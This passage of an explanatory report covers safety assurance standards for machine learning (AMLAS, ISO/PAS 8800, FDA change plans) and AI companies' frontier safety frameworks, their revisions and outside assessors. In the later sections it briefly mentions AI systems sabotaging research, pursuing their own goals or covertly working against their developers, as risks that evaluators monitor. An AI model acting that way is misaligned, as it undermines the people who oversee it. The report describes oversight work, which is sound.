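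ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes two further problems. Extra examples of everyday situations can bias a model against rare but real ones. If a model keeps learning while in use, its behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. According to the report, some functional-safety standards forbid AI outright.

Even a model that does not learn in use may soon be out of date. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, expect the time between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks. A year-long safety assessment would then describe a model the manufacturer had already replaced.

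### AMLAS on a pedestrian detector

Hawkins and colleagues work at the University of York, where Tim Kelly had written the thesis on safety cases that the FDA cited for infusion pumps. Their method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), describes how developers can build a safety case alongside the model. The text uses "shall" for required steps, but York offers it only as guidance.

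AMLAS has six stages. The table applies them to a component that finds pedestrians at a crossing, using examples from the guidance:

| Stage | What the developers do | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out what the component must do for the whole car to be safe | From 50 metres away, identify people on or close to the crossing in their correct positions |
| 2. Requirements | Turn this into measurable targets | Detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and locate them to within 5 pixels, in any pose and in the expected lighting |
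| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the pictures | Use pictures taken from the height of the car's own camera, in sunlight, under cloud, with headlights and under street lamps |
| 4. Learning | Train several models and choose one | If bright sunlight causes errors, collect more sunlit pictures and train again |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on difficult data that its developers have not seen | Combine hazards, such as fog, rain and ice together |
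| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system and monitor it in use | Return control to the driver if it gets darker than the developers assumed |

At each stage the developers add an argument and its evidence to the safety case, and they may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad.

An accuracy of 0.93 allows seven errors in every hundred decisions, so the rest of the car has to compensate. In another of the guidance's examples, a model is right 80% of the time, and the car accepts the majority verdict from several consecutive camera frames. Suppose it uses five frames and the errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then:

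0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if a pedestrian's dark coat blends into a wall, the model will probably miss that person in all five frames, and voting across them will not help. This is one reason to test the whole system in realistic scenarios, as AMLAS requires, instead of relying on the model's score.

Data coverage is harder still. Hawkins and colleagues consider a model that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. That gives 16,856 combinations, not counting other factors such as dirt on the lens. Some pictures are also too dangerous to collect, such as a child running in front of a fast car. AMLAS lets developers leave gaps if they explain why the gaps do not matter. The value of the safety case therefore depends on the quality of these explanations,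 as with recorded exceptions to MISRA C.

Mathematical proof does not remove the difficulty. A tool may prove that a model gives the same answer for one picture if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof gives little information about how the model performs in rain.

### Who used AMLAS

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian-braking component, is the fullest car example of the University of York's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) in use. It works through all six AMLAS stages, which call for 34 pieces of documentation, but the component ran only in simulation. AMLAS also lists a satellite system for detecting wildfires, likewise tried on a simulated mission, and an AI system that advises on treating sepsis. These projects show that engineers can follow the method, but not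 that it prevents accidents.

NHS Digital, then the technology agency of England's health service, wrote a supplement to AMLAS for makers of medical software. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, asks them to involve doctors and nurses from the start. It adds a safety requirement for data drift, which occurs when the patients a model is used on come to differ from those in its training data. It also asks makers to check explicitly for bias, which AMLAS's four tests of data (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance) do not name. The supplement adds to AMLAS without weakening it, and like AMLAS it is advisory.

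### ISO/PAS 8800

York says on its website that new standards refer to AMLAS, but doesn't name them. The best-documented connection between AMLAS and an international standard is Simon Burton, a fellow of the York programme who reviewed the first draft of AMLAS while working at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. He then led the ISO project that produced ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), and was a professor at York by the time it came out, according to the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024).

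In an earlier University of York interview, *Shaping the problems that need solving*, Burton complained that structures in safety industries had become "calcified", particularly in the language and setting of standards. He thought the York programme could disrupt them because it studied autonomy across industries, and said the next phase was to feed its research "into reality". By his own account, then, a committee leader wanted to carry ideas from York into practice, though he did not say which ones reached the ISO text.

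ISO/PAS 8800 overlaps heavily with AMLAS. Under both, developers derive requirements for the model from requirements for the vehicle, set requirements for the data, test the model and assemble an assurance argument. Both concentrate on supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples. This overlap is weak evidence of borrowing, since any competent guide to machine learning would cover data, training and testing.

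ISO's document also covers more. It has chapters on managing safety work and maintaining datasets, calls for developers to analyse how faults in the data could cause harm, and addresses random hardware errors. It works alongside the standards carmakers already use. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, keeps the ISO 26262 development process for the vehicle and applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system within it. A supplier with years of ISO 26262 records can therefore build on its existing process instead of replacing it.

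ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for a "project-specific assurance argument" and does not prescribe how safe a model must be. In a passage that Joyce and colleagues quote, it states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would bring the remaining risk low enough. This approach is probably right for a technology that changes so quickly. But carmakers made ISO 26262 binding by writing it into contracts, which is easier to do with a list of activities than with an argument that somebody has to judge.

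The 2025 proposal *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* identifies a more serious gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. Suppose a regulator accepts one pedestrian death per 100 million miles, and the car needs to brake for a pedestrian once every 10,000 miles. The car may then fail fatally once in every 10,000 times it needs to brake. The camera may miss one person in 100 if radar catches 99 of every 100 people the camera misses, but only one in 1,000 if radar catches 90.

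The camera's target therefore depends on estimates about traffic and other parts of the car. According to the proposal, the existing standards do not supply this breakdown for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. AMLAS has the same limitation, and its argument includes an explicit assumption that the requirements given to the model are correct.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the use of language models in cars and finds the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete. That specification has only a few short sections on value alignment, or whether a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. A carmaker that buys a language model also depends on the provider for evidence about how it was built, whereas AMLAS expects developers to specify and check the training data themselves.

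ISO voted on this publicly available specification from August to October 2024 and published it that December. The committee has until the end of 2030 to convert it into another type of document, and it has begun early. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a March 2026 proposal for part of a full international standard, would set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts would add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. A full standard needs broader support than the specification did, so established firms will have more opportunity to resist expensive clauses.

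### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report, starts from IEC 61508 instead of from the safety case. It sorts uses of AI by how far existing functional-safety standards can cover the technology and by how much the AI can affect the final system. An annex examines how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. Like AMLAS, the report covers data, testing and monitoring, but none of its main chapters is about building a safety argument, which is the centre of AMLAS.

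One of its suggestions is to let a simpler function supervise the AI and keep the system within safe limits. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks had protected against faulty software in much the same way. With such a supervisor, developers don't have to prove that the model is always right, but the approach works only where engineers can define the safe limits. They can easily do so for the temperature of a reactor, but it is hard for a car deciding whether an object is a person.

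The report contains no requirements, but four months after its publication ISO/IEC registered a successor, TS 22440, whose first part is titled "Requirements". *Artificial intelligence*, a notice of the project from the German standards body DIN, says the new text is for use with existing functional-safety standards. TS 22440 covers the same three uses of AI as the report: inside a safety function, supervised by a conventional safety function, and as a tool for designing a safety function.

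Replacing a report with a specification that contains requirements strengthens the guidance, at least in form. The specification's strength will depend on how many of the report's suggestions become requirements. The comment period on a draft of its third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026.

### Ten principles for medical devices

Medical regulators wrote their own guidance and passed it on almost unchanged. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued ten principles, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*. These include using data that represent the intended patients, keeping training data separate from test data, and monitoring the model after release. The three agencies said the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to which they all belong, could develop the principles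 further.

The forum published a draft in July 2024. Al-Faruque (2024), in *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators*, found the draft's principles identical to the 2021 text. The final version, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), is dated 27 January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call its principles "practically identical" to the originals. The matching text makes this a much clearer case of adoption than the overlap between AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800.

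The principles stayed intact partly because those who wrote them sat on the body that adopted them. They were also easy to accept, because a developer can agree that data should represent the intended patients without committing to any number of patients, and no country had to change its law.

IMDRF is now making the ten principles more precise. Its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, has an appendix that links each principle to steps in a device's life. Other appendices list common performance measures and the information that labels should contain. These would be more useful to an inspector than the original ten sentences, though the draft is still guidance.

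### The precertification pilot

The FDA was meanwhile testing precertification, a more radical idea it had proposed in 2017. The agency would assess a software company and then let that company's products reach the market with less review. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* explains that the agency would base its decision partly on how much it trusted the manufacturer.

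Mintz (2023), a law firm, reports that the FDA accepted only nine manufacturers into the pilot and limited it to products on the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent already on sale. Few products qualified, so the agency had little to test the scheme on.

The pilot ended in September 2022. The FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing powers, and the FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program* says a new system "would require a legislative change". At least one expert had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority. Congress could grant that authority but, as with certification in the chemical industry, approving a company's management would not ensure good results, because a well-run company can still make a bad device.

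### Change plans

A less ambitious idea, the predetermined change control plan, succeeded. The FDA normally requires a new application when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a device, which would be slow and expensive for a model that its maker retrains several times a year. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency proposed that a manufacturer describe future changes in its first application, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. If the FDA accepted the plan, the manufacturer could make those changes without applying again.

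Congress put the idea into law in December 2022, in the same spending bill that created the cybersecurity duties of section 524B. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA authorise such plans for medical devices with or without AI. The agency published draft guidance for AI devices in 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024. According to *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, a plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

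Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours in scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on images from new makes of scanner. The new version must find at least 90% of tumours and correctly clear at least 85% of healthy patients, and must not do worse than the old version in any age group. After retraining, the model finds 92% of tumours and clears 87% of healthy patients. But among patients over 75 it finds only 84% of tumours, where the old version found 90%, so the company may not release it. The company also may not use the plan to make the software detect a different disease, which would need a new application.

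The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has already used a plan in this way. It had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as for the original device, keep each patient's data within one dataset, and show that the update was no worse for particular groups of patients. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the FDA had authorised the plan with the original device, so the update needed no new submission. The protocol also followed good machine learning practice. Voluntary principles can thus become binding for one product when a manufacturer writes them into a plan that the FDA authorises.

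The manufacturer proposes the limits, but it cannot relax them later without going back to the agency. A company might still retrain repeatedly until one version happens to pass the test. AMLAS reduces this risk by hiding the verification data from developers, and a good plan would need a similar safeguard.

Change plans also required a smaller change in the law than precertification would have. Under these plans, the FDA still examines each device before sale and decides in advance which changes are acceptable, whereas precertification would have moved much of its attention from the product to the company. That probably made it easier for Congress to approve the plans. They also saved manufacturers work, as FDA recognition of standards had done since 1997.

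### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

The FDA authorised 168 devices with machine learning in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined their public summaries:

| Item | Devices | Share of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a predetermined change control plan | 28 | 16.7% |
| Summary mentions cybersecurity | 91 | 54.2% |
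| Summary gives patients' sex | 73 | 43.5% |
| Summary gives patients' race or ethnicity | 26 | 15.5% |

The 28 plans came from manufacturers in nine countries, and 15 were for devices reviewed by the radiology panel. The final guidance came out in December of that year, so nearly all of these manufacturers had worked from the statute and the draft. The share of devices with a plan may have risen since. A low share is not necessarily a failure, because a manufacturer that does not intend to retrain its model does not need a plan.

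The gaps in disclosure are harder to excuse. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure that performed impressively but was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were male. A hospital would want to know that before using such a model on women. The FDA may see these figures in a confidential application, but for more than half of the devices it authorised in 2024, the public summary did not state how many women were in the data.

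## 2023 to 2026: safety frameworks written by AI companies

Frontier safety frameworks are published policies on how an AI company tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by the end of 2025. The frameworks are comparable to the change plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices, but a device maker must go back to the FDA to relax its plan, while each AI company chose its own limits and can rewrite them.

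### How a framework works

A framework usually starts with a capability threshold, a description of something dangerous that a model might be able to do. The company tests whether a model can do it. If the model can, the framework requires the company to add stronger safeguards, and a named executive or committee decides whether they are good enough.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, describes both. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert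 to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during the model's development.

Safeguards take two main forms. One limits what users can get from the model, for example with classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. The other protects the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the classifiers.

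Testing has turned out to be harder than the companies expected. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use them to argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish, according to Anthropic (2026).

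Companies also differ in who makes the final decision. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found that some give the main responsibility to one person, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and others to a group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. In both cases, the company that wants to sell the model also judges whether it is safe enough.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

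AI systems that could do AI research by themselves might improve so quickly that other dangerous abilities would appear before anyone was ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore includes a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic can reach in two ways.

The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if the computing power companies use and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and doubling the speed would raise it to 9 × 9 = 81. The second also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the increase and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

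To decide whether it has crossed the threshold, Anthropic follows these steps:

1. Its experts collect test results and other evidence and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between.
2. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release.
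4. They send the decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway.
5. If a model has crossed the threshold and the public report leaves out important evidence, at least one outside expert must review the full version.

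The outside expert may receive the report up to a week after the board does, and has 30 days to comment but no veto. Crossing the threshold also commits Anthropic to measures such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search those records for sabotage, but it does not automatically stop a release.

Anthropic came close to the threshold in August 2026, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator.

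Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the decision rested on judgment. Even a figure above 2 would not have settled the question, because other conditions also applied. In July Anthropic had also clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be. It reasons that AI may only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes. This is a sensible definition of runaway self-improvement, but it lets a company come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without triggering the extra measures.

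### From one company to twelve

METR introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023. OpenAI adopted one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic had hoped that its own policy would start a "race to the top", and it credits that policy with encouraging both companies to adopt theirs.

Governments then encouraged other companies to join. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, all from signatories. By that count, eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the promise ten months after the deadline, and the commitments carried no penalty.

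The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, also published guidance on what a framework should contain. Like MISRA's guidelines for car software, it came from companies that would bear the cost of following it. Ziosi and colleagues cite the Forum's finding that frameworks increasingly share a structure but often differ in terminology and in how companies carry them out.

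METR's comparison shows which elements were common:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people use the model | 12 | None |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
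| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Every policy promised oversight, which can cost little. But a third of the policies had no conditions for halting development, and a halt could make a company lose its place in the market. This fits the theory that firms resist the most expensive clauses, though some of the companies were also addressing different risks. Cohere's framework, for example, concentrates on problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophes.

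Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Signatories to the European code of practice also agree to produce one. Anthropic meets these requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and still describes the policy as voluntary. It can therefore change the more ambitious promises in the policy without necessarily changing the document it wrote for regulators.

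### Revisions to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not fully followed the first version of its policy. According to Anthropic (2026), one set of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests in one area were also not designed to show a required safety margin, which was meant to give warning before further training took a model past a threshold.

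The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. It responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by changing the rules. It extended the three-month interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests, and it dropped the numerical margin because nobody could calculate it reliably. Both reasons are plausible. A factory owner who missed a deadline set by HSE could make the same arguments, but HSE would decide whether to accept them.

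The main changes since 2023 went in both directions:

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between full evaluations | Three months | Six months (October 2024) | Looser |
| Models that can copy themselves and operate independently | Stricter safeguards apply automatically | Anthropic carries out more tests and prepares safeguards faster (October 2024) | Looser |
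| Insiders that the stricter security standard need not stop | Highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | All sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state (May 2025) | Looser |
| Lower threshold for automated research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | None (February 2026) | Dropped |
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic will not train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations (February 2026) | Looser |
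| Public account of overall risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A regular Risk Report that also covers gaps in safeguards (February 2026) | Tighter |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic chooses | The Trust must approve the choice and can request a review (April 2026) | Tighter |
| Staff who see the unredacted Risk Report | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees (July 2026) | Looser |
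| Omissions from the public Risk Report | No duty to disclose them | Anthropic must disclose that each one exists (July 2026) | Tighter |

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied that standard to a model, and the timing invites suspicion. The company explained that the main danger from models at that level was large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk.

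Anthropic removed the entry-level research threshold from its policy two weeks after deciding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. When it made that decision, the company acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Some of that work remained in place after the revision. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the new policy addresses sabotage by AI systems separately.

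### The end of the unconditional pause

The most important change came in February 2026, when Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and this commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to follow its industry recommendations if other companies do not.

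Anthropic gave three reasons. First, tests had not clearly shown when a model was dangerous, so reaching a threshold did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the US government had become more interested in competition and economic growth than in safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the highest-level safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND study which found that stopping top-priority attacks by the most capable states was "currently not possible". It also argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

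The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which concern a model at or near the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. If it has strong evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control.
- Every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. If Anthropic has good evidence of this, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

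Neither applies in a close race where one rival is careless, which is when a promise to pause would put the company at the greatest disadvantage and is perhaps most needed. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research organisation, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It values the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

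Both arguments have merit. A promise that Anthropic expected to break would have given false reassurance. But the original policy was supposed to require safeguards before a model's launch even when competition made that difficult, and competition was foreseeable in 2023.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals and Google's new threshold

OpenAI had already made some of its requirements depend on competitors. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

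OpenAI reasons, much as Anthropic does, that a safeguard on one model prevents little harm if a criminal can get the same help from another. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. If two companies had this clause and each judged the other careless, both could lower their standards a step at a time and still claim to be the more careful one. The duty to announce each adjustment makes this harder to do quietly.

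The same revision dropped persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as its rules on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. No committee had to reconcile the two decisions, so a model's ability to manipulate people can trigger safeguards under Google DeepMind's framework but has no threshold under OpenAI's.

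### Scoring promises and frameworks

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined sixteen companies that had accepted eight commitments first made in 2023, on matters such as outside testing and security. It judged the companies' disclosures against specific criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

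The study counted only public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much an outsider could verify than of what the companies did. Some companies had also joined later than others and had less time to act.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate.

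If people make 10,000 attempts a year to get weapons instructions from a model and its safeguards stop 99.9% of them, ten attempts succeed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the ten could lead to an attack and how many attacks the company considers tolerable. Unless it sets that tolerable number, the company can call almost any safeguard sufficient. A chemical company using IEC 61508 has to choose a tolerable accident rate before it can work out how reliable its protection must be.

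A reasonable objection to this standard is that an invented probability could give false confidence. A chemical company can estimate how often pressure rises in a vessel, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks. The study scored only documents, so a company could raise its score by writing a better policy without changing its conduct.

Ziosi and colleagues compared five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with risk-management standards such as ISO 31000 and the medical device standard ISO 14971. They gave no scores and looked for what each kind of document could learn from the other:

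| Subject | Company frameworks | International standards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Specific to advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons | General methods for finding any risk |
| Trigger for action | A model's capability, often without a stated link to likelihood or severity | Risk criteria that the organisation must justify |
| Resources for safety work | Often unclear or missing | Top management must provide enough |
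| Outside testing | Included in some, to varying degrees | Rarely included |
| Reporting serious incidents | Included in some | Not explicit in the general standards |
| Updates | Whenever the company chooses | Typically every few years |

They recommend that future standards combine the two. The standards would tie thresholds to the likelihood and severity of harm and list the decisions that each test result can trigger, such as releasing the model, strengthening safeguards or stopping development. They also want the executives who manage risk to be clearly separate from the people who oversee them. The comparison supports Stelling and colleagues' main criticism, but it is not entirely independent of their study, because Simeon Campos worked on both.

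### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders need access to a company to judge what it does, beyond the framework it publishes. METR's early reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show what such access can add. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research and accepted its conclusion because of evidence that emerged later. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

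In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

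METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made these cuts and whether its own findings depended on the removed evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

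OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each a separate task, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out many of the terms, and Transluce has published its own:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may examine | What it may publish |
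|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, to see whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports; it needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Findings, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
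| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models, including their written reasoning | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons as the work progresses, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller, six-week project starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment. It can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings.

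Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give assessors the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because a company may use its most capable models for its own research long before it sells them. Apollo's work partly addresses this by covering how models behave during internal use.

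*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that even good access would not be enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for financial auditors, considers it too small for the job, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

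The last objection is the hardest to answer. INPO's nuclear inspectors also come from within their industry, but an insurer and a regulator can act on their findings, whereas METR can only publish its concerns. Publication could still embarrass a company that had understated its risks, as the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates in August shows. Before Apollo Research signed with OpenAI, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions.

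## 2023 to 2026: the European code of practice and the late technical standards

The European Commission can fine an AI company or order its model off the market, whereas METR can only publish its concerns. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets broad duties and leaves much of the technical detail to voluntary documents. Harmonised standards are meant to cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a code of practice covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Independent experts finished the code in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The standards took so long that legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

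### Two voluntary documents with different legal effects

*AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing on the law's timetable, states that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, although the Commission describes the code as comparable to them. A company can use its adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still decide that the evidence is inadequate.

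The Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The code is therefore the only official compliance guide of its kind for these models.

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so this chapter covers only a few companies.

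### Writing the code

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened the drafting process for the code in September 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the text to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts chaired four working groups and published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025.

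Participants could comment on the drafts but had no vote, so a minority could not block the text as it can at ISO. The chairs could settle disputed points themselves, which helps explain how they finished in about ten months.

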